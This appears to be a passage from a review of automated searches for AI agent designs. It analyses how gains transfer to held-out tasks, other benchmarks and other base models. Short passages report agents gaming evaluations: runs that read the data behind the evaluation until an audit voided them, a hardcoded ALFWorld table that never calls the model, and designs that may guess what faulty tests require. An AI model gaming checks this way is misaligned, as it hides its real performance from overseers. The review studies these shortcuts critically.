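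The last two versions score the same on the search tasks but differ by 4.6 points on new ones, so the search score alone could not have identified the better design. Most of the held-out gain came with the ban on task-specific edits. Despite the ban, the agents' reports seem to have led the search towards edits that fit only the search tasks, until the last step removed some of them. This explanation fits the numbers, but 4.6 points is only about 2 standard errors, and comparing single searches cannot separate the effect of a rule from luck.

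The headline result is the best score among these versions, which were all tested on the same 450 tasks. If the held-out scores influenced the choice of the final method, selection again inflates the result slightly. With so few versions, this would add at most 1 or 2 points, far less than the gain.

The tasks are also new only in a limited sense. SWE-bench Verified covers twelve code repositories, and 231 of its 500 tasks come from Django. A random split puts different Django bugs in each set, so a design that handles Django's test suite well will do better on both. Over all 500 tasks, the success rate rose from 59.3% to 70.1% on Django and from 35.2% to 58.0% on Sphinx, but barely changed on scikit-learn, where it started at 73.4%.

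### TerminalWorld: three more tasks solved

Zhang, Dai and colleagues tested DarwinX on TerminalWorld, another benchmark of command-line work. DarwinX keeps an archive of designs and accepts a change only if its gains exceed its losses and the losses stay within a set limit. It can also merge designs that solve different tasks. The search used 94 tasks and left 41 for testing, with one attempt at each.

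With Claude Opus 4.8, the initial agent solved 25 of the 41 tasks and the discovered design solved 28. With GPT-5.5, they solved 20 and 23. Both gains are 7.3 percentage points, nearly as large as the gain in *Harness Compass*, but the evidence for them is much weaker. Even if the discovered design solved every task the initial agent did plus three more, two equally good designs would produce a split this one-sided 25% of the time.

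Infrastructure errors also make the GPT-5.5 result less certain. They caused three of the initial agent's failures, and Zhang, Dai and colleagues did not rerun those trials. If the agent had solved all three tasks, it would have matched the discovered design's 23, though the discovered design also had one such error. In an earlier round of tests, rerunning trials with these errors raised the scores of four other designs from the same search by 5 to 10 tasks each. The Opus 4.8 comparison has no remaining infrastructure errors.

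After those reruns, the four designs solved 24, 25, 26 and 27 tasks. Zhang, Dai and colleagues had merged such specialists into the final design, which solved 28, and they take that result as evidence that keeping a varied archive helps. The ranking fits that view, but each design solved only one more task than the one below it, and one of the specialists did worse than the initial agent.

The search score was no use for predicting performance on new tasks. It rose from 50.5% to 100% on the subset of training tasks that the search used for screening. Zhang, Dai and colleagues say that this score overfits, and they rely on the held-out tasks instead.

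### Gains with a weaker model

The Quality-Diversity paper reports the largest gains on new tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 edited the agent design for Qwen3.6-27B, a much weaker model. The search ran each task three times before accepting a change, and ordinary code rather than a language model computed the statistics. The final design was run on the test tasks once, after the search had ended.

On six benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2, it gained between 9 and 15.5 points on the test tasks, and all six gains were statistically significant. They were 86% to 147% as large as the gains on the training tasks. Ratios above 100% are unsurprising when both gains have wide margins of error.

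The strongest result came from AppWorld, where agents carry out requests through simulated apps. The gain was 15.5 points on 168 test tasks, or 6.4 standard errors. But rerunning the unchanged initial agent moved its score by about 9 points. This suggests that scores can vary between runs for reasons the standard error, calculated task by task, does not capture. The gain is larger than that shift, but 6.4 standard errors probably overstates the certainty.

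On SWE-bench, the same method gained 13.9 points on 101 training tasks but only 5.1 on 26 test tasks. The paper calls this result preliminary. With so few test tasks, the true gain could be zero or as large as in training.

The table lists the main held-out results. The margins are approximate 95% margins from the rule of thumb for paired results, except in the last row, where the margin is calculated from the paper's test statistic.

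| Search | Benchmark and base model | Test tasks | Initial agent | Discovered design | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHE, Wang and colleagues | Terminal-Bench 2.1, Claude Opus 4.6 | 34, two runs | 63.3% | 64.5% | +1.2 ± 11 to 16 |
| AHE, Wang and colleagues | Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.4 | 34, two runs | 72.1% | 72.1% | 0.0 ± 11 to 15 |
| AHE, Wang and colleagues | Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.4 mini | 34, two runs | 54.4% | 53.0% | −1.4 ± 12 to 17 |
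| AHE, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 | 450 | 51.6% | 54.7% | +3.1 ± 5 |
| Harness Compass, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 | 450 | 51.6% | 60.4% | +8.8 ± 5 |
| DarwinX, Zhang, Dai and colleagues | TerminalWorld, Claude Opus 4.8 | 41 | 61.0% | 68.3% | +7.3 ± 15 |
| DarwinX, Zhang, Dai and colleagues | TerminalWorld, GPT-5.5 | 41 | 48.8% | 56.1% | +7.3 ± 15 |
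| *Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity* | SWE-bench, Qwen3.6-27B | 26 | not given here | not given here | +5.1 ± 13 |

### Why the results differ

The results from Wang and colleagues and from *Harness Compass* conflict less than they appear to. If AHE had truly gained 8.8 points with one of Wang and colleagues' models, an experiment on 34 tasks would have detected the gain between a fifth and a third of the time. Both results could be right even if the two methods were equally good.

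Differences in room for improvement probably explain some of the remaining difference. Both teams used GPT-5.4 and began with a bare shell, but Wang and colleagues ran the model at high reasoning effort, while Zhang, Zhou and colleagues turned extended reasoning off. A model that reasons at length may already take the steps that a discovered checklist would add.

*Task-CoEvolve* (2026) supports this explanation. Its search with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Terminal-Bench 2.1 started from an existing agent that solved 70.8% of the tasks, and the best of ten candidates only equalled it, even on the search tasks. If all eleven designs had been equally good, the starting agent would have finished first only about one time in ten, so the edits may have made it slightly worse. Ding and colleagues likewise found no gain on the search tasks when they ran AHE with Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified. By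 contrast, the gain of at least 9 points on Terminal-Bench 2 was with the much weaker Qwen3.6-27B.

Search tasks also vary in how informative they are about the test tasks. Many of the bugs in fifty SWE-bench tasks come from the same few repositories as those in the other 450. Terminal-Bench tasks include training an image classifier, building a compiler and recovering a damaged database, so a lesson from one may not help with the next. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found that the gain from a search on only three tasks carried over to new tasks of the same family, though it was largest on the original three.

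The searches also differed in the quality of their feedback. Wang and colleagues ran each search task once per design and chose the winner on 10 validation tasks. The Quality-Diversity search ran each task three times and tested whether a change was significant. *Harness Compass* chose its winner on 50 tasks and restricted the edits. Because these experiments differ in several respects, they cannot establish which difference matters most. Running both AHE and *Harness Compass* on both benchmarks, with the same reasoning setting and several searches each, would make this much clearer.

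The baseline also limits what a positive result means. A gain over a bare shell may only recover tools that engineers would have added anyway. DarwinX started from a harder baseline, Salesforce's own agent Monet. The design it found solved one more TerminalWorld task than Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, with the same model. Xu reports designs on par with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on held-out tasks. That would be a useful result for an automated search, but it is not evidence that the search outperforms skilled engineers.

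### Shortcuts that survive new tasks

Ding and colleagues found that the discovered design did worse than the initial agent on held-out tasks in 5 of the 21 settings with a significant search gain. Two of the five were on SWE-bench Verified, where the search gains had been 8.3 and 12.5 points. They had found no shortcuts and no effect of extra computation in either, so they attributed the whole gain to possible general improvement. Selection error is a likely explanation, because they tested significance by comparing the discovered design with the initial agent on the same tasks used to select that design.

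New tasks from the same benchmark can fail to reveal that a design is specialized to that benchmark. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, one search raised a very small model's score by 100 percentage points. The discovered design contained a table of where to look for 47 kinds of object and fixed recipes, such as using the fridge to cool something. It never called the language model. Such a program can handle new ALFWorld tasks as well as old ones, and Ding and colleagues do not list it among the designs that fell below the initial agent on held-out tasks.

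*Bad Genius* (2026) explains why this happens. A shortcut that fits particular tasks raises the search score more than the held-out score, so comparing the two scores reveals it. But the search and held-out tasks share the same rules and format, so a shortcut that fits the whole benchmark raises both scores. Detecting this kind of shortcut requires changing the rules or testing the design on another benchmark.

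## Other benchmarks, subjects and programming languages

Testing a design on a second benchmark should expose shortcuts that work throughout the first, such as the ALFWorld table of household objects. But a design may also gain little on the second benchmark because no design would help much there, for example when the base model lacks the necessary knowledge.

A native design helps to tell these cases apart, since it indicates how much a search can gain on the new benchmark. This gives a second ratio to set beside the retained share:

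share of the native gain = gain of the transferred design / gain of the native design

Both gains come from the new benchmark, with the same base model and baseline. This ratio often differs from the retained share because some benchmarks leave more room for improvement than others.

### From school mathematics to other subjects

In 2024, Hu and colleagues tested the three best designs from their MGSM search on seven other benchmarks, still with GPT-3.5. Two of these, GSM8K and GSM-Hard, are closely related to MGSM, which consists of GSM8K problems translated into other languages. GSM-Hard consists of GSM8K problems with larger numbers. SVAMP and ASDiv contain simpler word problems from other sources, and the remaining three benchmarks cover reading, general knowledge and science.

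| Benchmark | Best hand-made agent | Best MGSM design | Second and third MGSM designs | Native design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (the search benchmark) | 39.0 | 53.4 | 50.2, 47.4 | 53.4 |
| GSM8K | 43.6 | 69.5 | 64.5, 64.9 | none |
| GSM-Hard | 18.0 | 31.2 | 30.1, 27.6 | none |
| SVAMP | 78.5 | 81.5 | 82.6, 80.6 | none |
| ASDiv | 89.2 | 91.8 | 89.9, 89.8 | none |
| DROP | 65.8 | 70.4 | 70.4, 71.9 | 79.4 |
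| MMLU | 65.9 | 62.4 | 67.0, 64.8 | 69.6 |
| GPQA | 31.6 | 28.6 | 28.7, 29.9 | 34.6 |

DROP scores are F1 scores, which give partial credit to an answer that shares words with the correct one. The other scores are percentages of correct answers, and most have a 95% margin of error of about 3 points.

The designs clearly transfer to GSM8K and GSM-Hard. The best one beats the best hand-made agent by 25.9 points on GSM8K and 13.2 on GSM-Hard, or about 11 and 6 standard errors. Simple repetition does not explain this, because a hand-made agent that samples five chain-of-thought answers and combines them solved 37.8% of GSM8K, only 2.9 points more than a single chain-of-thought answer. But both benchmarks are so similar to MGSM that this test is not much harder than a test on new MGSM questions.

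The same design leads by only 3.0 points on SVAMP and 2.6 on ASDiv. Plain chain-of-thought already solves 78% of SVAMP problems and 89% of ASDiv problems, so there is less to gain. Each lead is between 1.5 and 2.6 standard errors, depending on how strongly the agents' results correlate. But all three designs beat all seven hand-made agents on both benchmarks, so a small real advantage is likely.

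On DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark much further from the search tasks, the three designs beat the best hand-made agent by 4.6 to 6.1 points. Hu and colleagues give a 95% margin of ±0.9 for most DROP scores, which looks too small for 800 questions. Answers usually earn full marks or none, which would make the margin about ±3. Even then, the gains are at least 2 standard errors. The native design beat the same hand-made agent by 13.6 points, so the transferred designs achieved 34% to 45% of the native gain.

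For comparison, Hu and colleagues ran OPRO, a method that searches only for better prompts, directly on DROP. It scored 69.1, slightly below the designs discovered on mathematics tasks. This supports their view that a procedure can carry over to a new subject and can help more there than tuning the wording of a prompt for that subject.

The three designs show no clear advantage over hand-made agents on MMLU or GPQA. The best mathematics design scores below all seven hand-made agents on MMLU and below six of them on GPQA. One of the other two designs beats the best hand-made agent on MMLU by 1.1 points, which is less than one standard error. None of the three matches the best hand-made agent on GPQA.

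Comparing each design with the best of seven hand-made agents is a strict test, because the best score on the test questions is partly luck. Comparing averages is less strict and leads to the same conclusion. The three designs average 64.7 on MMLU and 29.1 on GPQA, while the seven hand-made agents average 65.0 and 30.1.

Hu and colleagues write that their designs "consistently outperform the baselines across all domains". Their results support this for mathematics and reading, but not for MMLU or GPQA. In the appendix they say more cautiously that the designs match the hand-made agents in science. They still claim an advantage on MMLU, but that advantage depends on one of the three designs.

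Even native searches gained only 3.7 points on MMLU and 3.0 on GPQA over the best hand-made agent, so the mathematics designs' weak results on these benchmarks do not show that they overfitted to mathematics. The small gains are consistent with the explanation that GPT-3.5 lacks the knowledge to answer many of these questions. DROP is a more informative test of transfer because a native search found a large gain there. The mathematics designs achieved less than half of that gain.

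### Repairs to repositories and programming exercises

Two teams, Zhang and colleagues (Darwin Gödel Machine) and Wu and colleagues (ModularRSI), have transferred designs in both directions between two kinds of programming work. They also reported results for designs discovered on the same kind of work they were tested on.

| Search method | Tasks in the search | Test benchmark | Initial agent | Transferred design | Native design | Retained share | Share of the native gain |
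|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% | 30.7% | 49% | 89% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot | SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 24.5% | 50.0% | 27% | 15% |
| ModularRSI | Terminal work | SWE-bench Verified | 73.4% | 75.8% | 76.4% | 49% | 80% |
| ModularRSI | Software repair | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 47.6% | 49.4% | 52.4% | 62% | 38% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench design transferred well to Polyglot, where its success rate corresponds to 65 of the 225 exercises, compared with 32 for the initial agent and 69 for the design found on Polyglot itself. The gain over the initial agent is 3.9 standard errors even if the results are independent, while the four-exercise gap between the two discovered designs is less than one standard error.

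The native design also had an advantage in this comparison, because 50 of the exercises had guided its search. It solved 19 of those 50 (38%). If it solved the same 19 in the full test, it solved 50 of the other 175 (28.6%). That is almost exactly the transferred design's success rate, so the search on Polyglot may have found nothing useful for Polyglot that the search on SWE-bench had not.

Transfer in the other direction was far weaker. The Polyglot design gained 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, and that gain may be due to chance. One plausible reason for the difference is that exercises and repository repairs both require the agent to read code, edit it and run tests, but a repair also requires it to find the fault and may involve changing several files. A search on small exercises would be less likely to produce tools for those extra steps.

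The scores exaggerate the asymmetry, though. The native design's 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified was measured on the same 200 tasks that the search used to pick its best agents, whereas the search did not use most of the exercises in the full Polyglot test. On new SWE-bench tasks, the native gain would probably be smaller than 30 points, and the transferred design's 4.5 points would then be a larger share of it.

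The base model is a more serious complication. It apparently changed along with the benchmark when the Polyglot design was tested on SWE-bench. Zhang and colleagues do not name the models used in these tests, but the baselines suggest that both also changed when the SWE-bench design was tested on Polyglot. The initial agent solves 14.2% of Polyglot with o3-mini and 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), the execution model in the SWE-bench search. The SWE-bench design's 28.9% on Polyglot is therefore an improvement only if it ran on o3-mini, and a loss of 3.1 points if it ran on Claude.

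If so, the SWE-bench design still helped on Polyglot even though both the benchmark and the model changed, which is more impressive than if only the benchmark had changed. The Polyglot design's failure is hard to interpret because its benchmark and model also both changed. That design gained 16.5 points on Polyglot with o3-mini but only 1.3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), so it had almost no advantage with Claude even on its original benchmark. Running it on SWE-bench Verified with o3-mini, where the initial agent scores 23.0%, would show how much of the loss comes from the benchmark.

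### From Python to other programming languages

SWE-bench Verified has only Python tasks, so testing the design found there on Polyglot added five languages that the search had not used. Its success on Polyglot is therefore some evidence of transfer between languages, although Zhang and colleagues do not report that result by language.

A search on only the Python exercises in Polyglot was a more direct test of transfer between languages. The best agent from that search did slightly better on Python than the agent from the search on all six languages, and slightly worse on the other five. On those five, it still clearly beat the initial agent and Aider, a hand-made coding agent whose developer has tested it against Polyglot for over a year.

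The advantage over the initial agent is the important result, because a design that mainly encoded facts about Python, such as how to run its test framework, should not have helped much with Rust or Java. The small differences between the two discovered agents are much less informative. The 225 exercises cover six languages, so each language has fewer than 40 on average, and at a success rate of 30%, a score on that many exercises has a standard error of about 7.5 points. Even without this noise, two separate searches would rarely find equally good agents.

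This is also a fairly easy test. The exercises have the same format in every language, and the base model already knows all six languages. A design that makes the model run the tests and correct its mistakes can help without containing anything specific to one language. Zhang and colleagues also used a model to diagnose failures in their Polyglot searches, and they told it that the agent must handle C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. If the Python-only search used the same instructions, this model was told about the other five languages even though the search included no tasks in them.

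### Terminal work and software repair

ModularRSI gives a cleaner comparison because the base model stayed the same throughout. Wu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview for two searches, one on 120 terminal tasks and the other on 120 software-repair tasks. Neither set contains benchmark tasks, so even the native designs in the table had to transfer to the benchmark, though from tasks of a similar kind.

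Each search produced one design, which is native to the benchmark used in that search and transferred to the other. Both designs beat the initial agent, Terminus-2, on both benchmarks, but the gains are small. Each agent tried the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 three times, so the repair design's gain of 1.9 points amounts to five more successes in 267 attempts. The standard error of such a difference is between 3 and 5 points, depending on how much information the repeated attempts add, so even the native design's gain of 4.9 points might be due to chance.

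Results on SWE-bench Verified are more precise because the benchmark has 500 tasks. The terminal design gained 2.4 points there, with a standard error of 1 to 2 points, and did about as well as the native design. The retained shares and shares of the native gain in the table are imprecise because each divides one uncertain number by another. The 80% share here, for example, reflects only a small difference between 2.4 and 3.0 points.

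The agent's reliability can also be measured by the proportion of tasks it solved in all three attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, the terminal design raised this proportion from 62.8% to 66.2%, nearly as much as the native design did. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the repair design left it unchanged at 30.3%, while the native design raised it to 36.0%. The repair design seems to have helped with a few borderline tasks without making the agent more reliable.

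The four positive results are more convincing together than any one alone, but they are not independent. They come from only two designs, and both are compared with the same baseline on each benchmark. If the initial agent scored low by chance in its baseline runs, both designs would look better than they are.

The method includes a selection step that may help designs transfer to other kinds of task. Before each task, a language model reads the task description and the descriptions of all the functions that the search has added, then activates only those that seem relevant. A function for long installations can therefore stay inactive during a small repair. This should prevent some harm on unfamiliar tasks, as long as the model chooses well. The transferred design is a library of functions with a way of choosing from it, rather than a fixed procedure that runs on every task.

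Terminal work and software repair are also similar, since in both the agent works through a shell, reads long outputs, tracks its progress and decides when it has finished. Wu and colleagues interpret the results as improvements in how an agent carries out its work. Their tests are consistent with this, but a design that only made Terminus-2 handle its shell better would produce the same pattern.

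They also ran two other search methods with the same terminal tasks, initial agent, base model and overall budget. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, ModularRSI's design scored 52.4%, AHE's 49.8% and Meta-Harness's 49.4%. This kind of comparison is needed to find out whether restricting edits improves transfer. But ModularRSI's lead over AHE is seven successes in 267 attempts, which is too small to rank the methods when each search was run only once.

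Larger sets of search tasks may also help. In a series of shorter searches, Wu and colleagues increased the number of tasks from 120 to 600, and accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose with each increase. Each search went through its whole set once, so larger sets also used more computation, and it is unclear whether the variety of tasks or the extra computation raised accuracy.

### A terminal design on SWE-bench Verified

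DarwinX also transferred a design from terminal work to software repair, with much stronger models. Zhang, Dai and colleagues searched for designs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with GPT-5.5, then ran the best one unchanged on SWE-bench Verified with Claude Opus 4.8. It solved 421 of the 500 tasks (84.2%).

They compare this with 80.8% for a different agent, which has a language server (a program that helps it navigate code) and a skill written for fixing bugs. The difference is 3.4 points, or 17 tasks, which is about 2 standard errors by the rule of thumb for paired results and 1.4 if the results are independent.

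This comparison doesn't include a SWE-bench Verified score for the initial agent, Salesforce's Monet, so neither the gain nor the retained share can be calculated. Monet might already have solved 84% of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.8, in which case the search on Terminal-Bench contributed nothing, or it might have solved far fewer. The comparison also lacks a native design, because the feedback available during a search on SWE-bench Verified measured whether the agent completed its run, not whether the repair passed the official tests.

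Zhang, Dai and colleagues conclude that the design preserved strong performance on repositories. The result supports this modest claim and rules out severe specialization, because a design tuned for terminal tasks still worked well on repairs. It does not show that the tuning helped.

### From synthetic requests to real browser tasks

The same team's largest gain is on WebArena-Infinity, a benchmark of 1,260 tasks in ten web applications, including Gmail, PayPal and GitLab. The search used 300 synthetic requests for the same ten applications. A program generated these requests from descriptions of the applications, without using the benchmark's tasks. A language model judged the attempts during the search, while ordinary code checked the results in the final test.

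With GPT-5.5 in both agents, the initial agent had a success rate of 43.5% and the discovered design 93.0%. These figures count a run as a failure if an audit found that it used a forbidden route, such as reading the data behind the evaluation. The audit changed 120 of the initial agent's successes to failures and 17 of the discovered design's. Counting those runs as successes would give rates of 53.0% and 94.4%, so the gain does not depend on the audit.

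A gain of nearly 50 points on more than a thousand tasks is too large to be due to chance, and it is good evidence that the search did more than raise the scores given by the language model that judged it. It is less clear whether the gain would transfer more widely. A lesson about how Gmail stores a draft would help with both the synthetic and the real tasks, but would be useless in an application outside the original ten.

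The initial agent was also easy to improve. Monet began as a coding agent, and Zhang, Dai and colleagues let it control a browser by writing JavaScript. It solved 95.8% of the tasks in one medical-records application but only 20.0% in a related one for prescriptions, which suggests specific faults that a search could repair. Browser Use, an existing browser agent, solved 86.1% of all tasks with the same model. The discovered design's 6.9-point lead over Browser Use is a better guide to what somebody choosing an agent would gain than its improvement over the initial agent. Even that comparison may favour Browser Use, because its runs did not go through the same audit.

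### Five benchmarks outside a mixed search

The search by Xu should be a good test of whether varied search tasks lead to wider transfer, because it mixed five benchmarks in every round. Xu also told the model that its design would later face entirely different benchmarks. The initial agent is 49 lines long and has a shell tool, a short prompt and a loop. GPT-5.6 Sol produced three designs, and after the search Xu tested one of them on SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE, BrowseComp-Plus, APEX-Agents and Claw-Eval.

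On benchmarks not used in the search, the design scored about 12.5 points above the initial agent on average, on par with Codex. On new tasks from the five search benchmarks, the average gain was 4.95 points. Taken at face value, the design retained about 250% of its gain, which would mean it helped more on unfamiliar benchmarks than on those used to find it.

The average is misleading because most of the gain comes from BrowseComp-Plus, where an agent answers research questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. Scores on the other four benchmarks stayed close to the initial agent's. If those four gained 1 point each, for example, BrowseComp-Plus would have to gain about 58 points to produce the same average.

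A basic fault in the initial agent probably explains this. The agent adds the full output of every command to the conversation and never shortens it, so a long search through documents can fill the model's context. The discovered design shortens outputs and condenses the history. The search found these useful, general improvements without seeing BrowseComp-Plus. But most hand-made agents already have them, which may be why Codex does about as well.

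The results on SWE-bench Verified are more surprising, since one of the five search benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro, has similar tasks. The score on new SWE-Bench Pro tasks rose in all three of Xu's searches with GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the design made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. A strong model with a shell may already solve most of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that it could solve with any design. In that case, the gain could be small even if the design is general and not overfitted.

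Xu then continued the search for two more rounds, using new tasks from Claw-Eval together with some old ones. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on Claw-Eval's multimodal tasks by 10.42 points, mainly through changes to how the agent views images. The earlier search on five varied benchmarks had produced a design that did no obvious harm elsewhere on average, but finding this large improvement took a search that included the new kind of work.

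### Faults in SWE-bench Verified

Most of these coding tests use SWE-bench Verified, so its reliability matters. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the benchmark's tasks, chosen from those that models often failed. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

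Zhang and colleagues tested the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot partly because the benchmark is less well known and therefore less likely to be in a model's training data.

These faults distort the scores themselves more than they distort a comparison of two designs on one model. If a test rejects every reasonable solution, both designs fail the task, and it adds nothing to the difference between them. The audit's 59.4% corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no design could pass any of these, a gain of 2.4 points over all 500 tasks would be a gain of 2.9 points over the other 418, so the faults would make the gain look smaller without changing which design scored higher.

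An agent can pass a faulty test by guessing the exact name or behaviour the test requires, or because its model remembers the original repair. DarwinX's design solved 421 tasks, three more than the 418 that the audit did not find faulty, so it must have passed at least three faulty tests. It leads the other agent by only 17 tasks. If the two agents passed different numbers of faulty tests, part of that lead may reflect guessing or memory rather than better repairs.

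The effect of exposure in training also partly cancels out when both designs use the same model, because both can draw on the same memory. But if the model has memorized a repair, the initial agent may already solve the task, which hides the gain from a better design. A design that shows the model more of the repository may also help it recall a repair that the initial agent would have missed, which creates a false gain. Comparing success rates cannot separate these two effects.

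Comparisons between models have no such protection, since one model may have seen more of the tasks than another. Prior exposure can also distort retained shares across benchmarks. If a model has memorized answers to SWE-bench Verified but not to Polyglot, the same improvement in a design can produce very different gains on the two.

Searching on faulty tasks could also push a design towards guessing arbitrary details that the tests require. This is possible in the Darwin Gödel Machine because the model that diagnoses failures is given the private tests, but Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and the edits and found no sign of it. If it did happen in any search on SWE-bench Verified, it would help the design found there but not designs transferred from Polyglot or terminal tasks, so transfer would look worse than it is.

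## Other base models

A new base model changes the scores of both the initial agent and the discovered design, so a test of transfer has to run both. With o3-mini, the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot design solved 30.7% of the exercises and the initial agent solved 14.2%, a gain of 16.5 points. The design scored higher with the Claude models, but its gain over the initial agent shrank to 1.3 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) (33.3% against 32.0%) and 1.2 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (36.8% against 35.6%).

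Anyone who changes base models also needs to know whether the design that won the search is still the best, because several designs can keep their gains and still change rank.

### A different winner on ARC

Hu and colleagues tested both points in 2024. They took the three designs from their ARC search that scored highest on the 60 test puzzles with GPT-3.5, and ran them with Claude Haiku, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet. The table compares the three designs with three of the hand-made agents. In Self-Refine, the model repeatedly criticises and revises its own answer.

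| Agent | GPT-3.5 | Claude Haiku | GPT-4 | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 6.0% | 4.3% | 17.7% | 25.3% |
| Several chain-of-thought answers, combined | 8.0% | 5.3% | 19.7% | 26.3% |
| Self-Refine | 6.7% | 6.3% | 23.0% | 39.3% |
| Discovered design, first with GPT-3.5 | 13.7% | 5.0% | 30.0% | 38.7% |
| Discovered design, second with GPT-3.5 | 13.3% | 8.3% | 32.3% | 39.7% |
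| Discovered design, third with GPT-3.5 | 12.7% | 9.7% | 37.0% | 48.3% |

The design that scored highest with GPT-3.5 scored slightly below Self-Refine on Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet. Both results are best treated as ties, because the differences are far smaller than the margins of error Hu and colleagues report, which are about 2.5 points for each Haiku score and 5.5 for each Sonnet score. On GPT-4 the same design led Self-Refine by 7 points. The design that came third with GPT-3.5 beat every other agent on all three new models, and led Self-Refine by 3.4, 14.0 and 9.0 points.

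The third-ranked design fits Hu and colleagues' claim that their agents "consistently outperform the hand-designed agents, with a substantial gap", but the top-ranked design does not.

The original ranking was not very firm, since the three designs got 41, 40 and 38 of 300 answers right with GPT-3.5. With Claude Sonnet, the first got 116 right and the third 145. The third design may have been the best all along, with GPT-3.5 solving too few puzzles to reveal it, or the designs may suit different models, as Hu and colleagues believe. The gap between the first and third designs moved by 10.6 percentage points between GPT-3.5 and Claude Sonnet, which would be 2.2 standard errors if all 300 answers were independent. They are not, so the true figure is lower and the first explanation remains possible.

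The ranking of hand-made agents also changes with the base model. Self-Refine did worse than combining several chain-of-thought answers with GPT-3.5, but 13 points better with Claude Sonnet. Picking a hand-made agent based on GPT-3.5 results and keeping it for Claude Sonnet would have sacrificed more performance than doing the same with the three discovered designs.

The runners-up are worth keeping and retesting on a new base model. On Claude Sonnet, the winner, a complicated design, scored no better than Self-Refine, while one of the two runners-up solved 48.3%. Retesting all three takes 900 answers, compared with 2,500 validation answers in the 25-round search. Picking the highest scorer adds some selection error, because the best of three equally good designs scores about 0.85 standard errors too high on average. Here that is 2 to 5 points, depending on how much the repeated answers reduce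 the standard error.

Hu and colleagues chose the three designs by their GPT-3.5 scores on these test puzzles, so those scores are probably too high and the shares of the gain retained on other models too low. The top-ranked design's gain over Self-Refine on Claude Haiku was −19% of its gain on GPT-3.5. Its share was 100% on GPT-4 and −9% on Claude Sonnet. The third-ranked design's shares on the same three models were 57%, 233% and 150%.

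### The two halves of the Darwin Gödel Machine's evidence

Zhang and colleagues retested one design from each of their two main searches. They found the SWE-bench Verified design using Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), and it raised that model's success rate from 20.0% to 50.0%. It raised the rate from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 23.0% to 33.0% with o3-mini. In percentage points, these gains are 135% and 33% of the original gain.

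Both gains are larger than chance would explain. Even if the results are independent, the gain is 9 standard errors with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 2.2 with o3-mini. The o3-mini gain is about 3 standard errors by the paired rule of thumb.

In one respect, the result with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is better evidence than the search result. The 50.0% from the search is the highest score among 80 candidates, so luck probably raised it. The 59.5% comes from a new run with a model that the search did not use, so the same luck cannot explain it. But the 200 tasks were apparently the ones that had guided the search, and a design fitted to those tasks could keep that advantage with any model.

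The design also changed how the models compared. In the initial agent, the two Claude models and o3-mini scored within 4 points of each other, and o3-mini came first. In the discovered design, their scores spanned 26.5 points, and o3-mini came last. Someone choosing a model based on its score in the initial agent would have had no reason to pay for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The design found in the Polyglot search, by contrast, retained only 8% of its gain with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) and 7% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With each model, it solved about three more of the 225 exercises than the initial agent did.

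A small gain on its own could be bad luck, so it is worth testing whether the gain has really changed. The standard error of a change in gain combines the errors of both gains:

SE(change) = √(SE(gain with old model)² + SE(gain with new model)²)

Even if all scores are treated as independent, the drop in gain from 16.5 points to 1.3 is 2.6 standard errors. On SWE-bench Verified, the drop from 30.0 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) to 10.0 with o3-mini is 3.1 standard errors, though selection error in the 50.0% score probably accounts for part of it. The rise to 40.5 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 1.7 standard errors, so it is safer to say that this design kept its full gain than that the gain grew.

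Zhang and colleagues conclude from each set of results that the improvements "generalize across FMs, rather than being tightly coupled to the specific FM" used in the search. (FM stands for foundation model, here the base model.) The SWE-bench Verified results support this, although o3-mini kept only a third of the gain. The Polyglot results don't, because the Polyglot design performs practically the same as the initial agent on the Claude models, and a true gain of even half the original size would be unlikely to produce both scores.

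Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) was also the designer model in the Polyglot search. The design it wrote more than doubled o3-mini's success rate but barely improved Claude's own. This makes sense because the scores that guided the search came from o3-mini. If a search fits a design to a model, it fits it to the one that runs the tasks, regardless of which model writes the code.

No Polyglot search used Claude as the execution model, so it is unknown whether one would have found a better design for Claude. Zhang and colleagues ran the Polyglot search three times and got consistent scores (an average of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points), but the cross-model results cover only one of the three designs. Another might have suited Claude better.

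### An exchange between GPT and DeepSeek

Neither of Zhang and colleagues' searches has a native design for the new model. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) supplies one by running separate searches with models from two families, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and exchanging the results. In each search, an agent revises its own code by studying records of its earlier revisions, without seeing any benchmark tasks or scores. Each search produced two designs, one from a line of revisions focused on new tools and one from a line focused on changing plans when something fails.

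They then ran all four designs on 120 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

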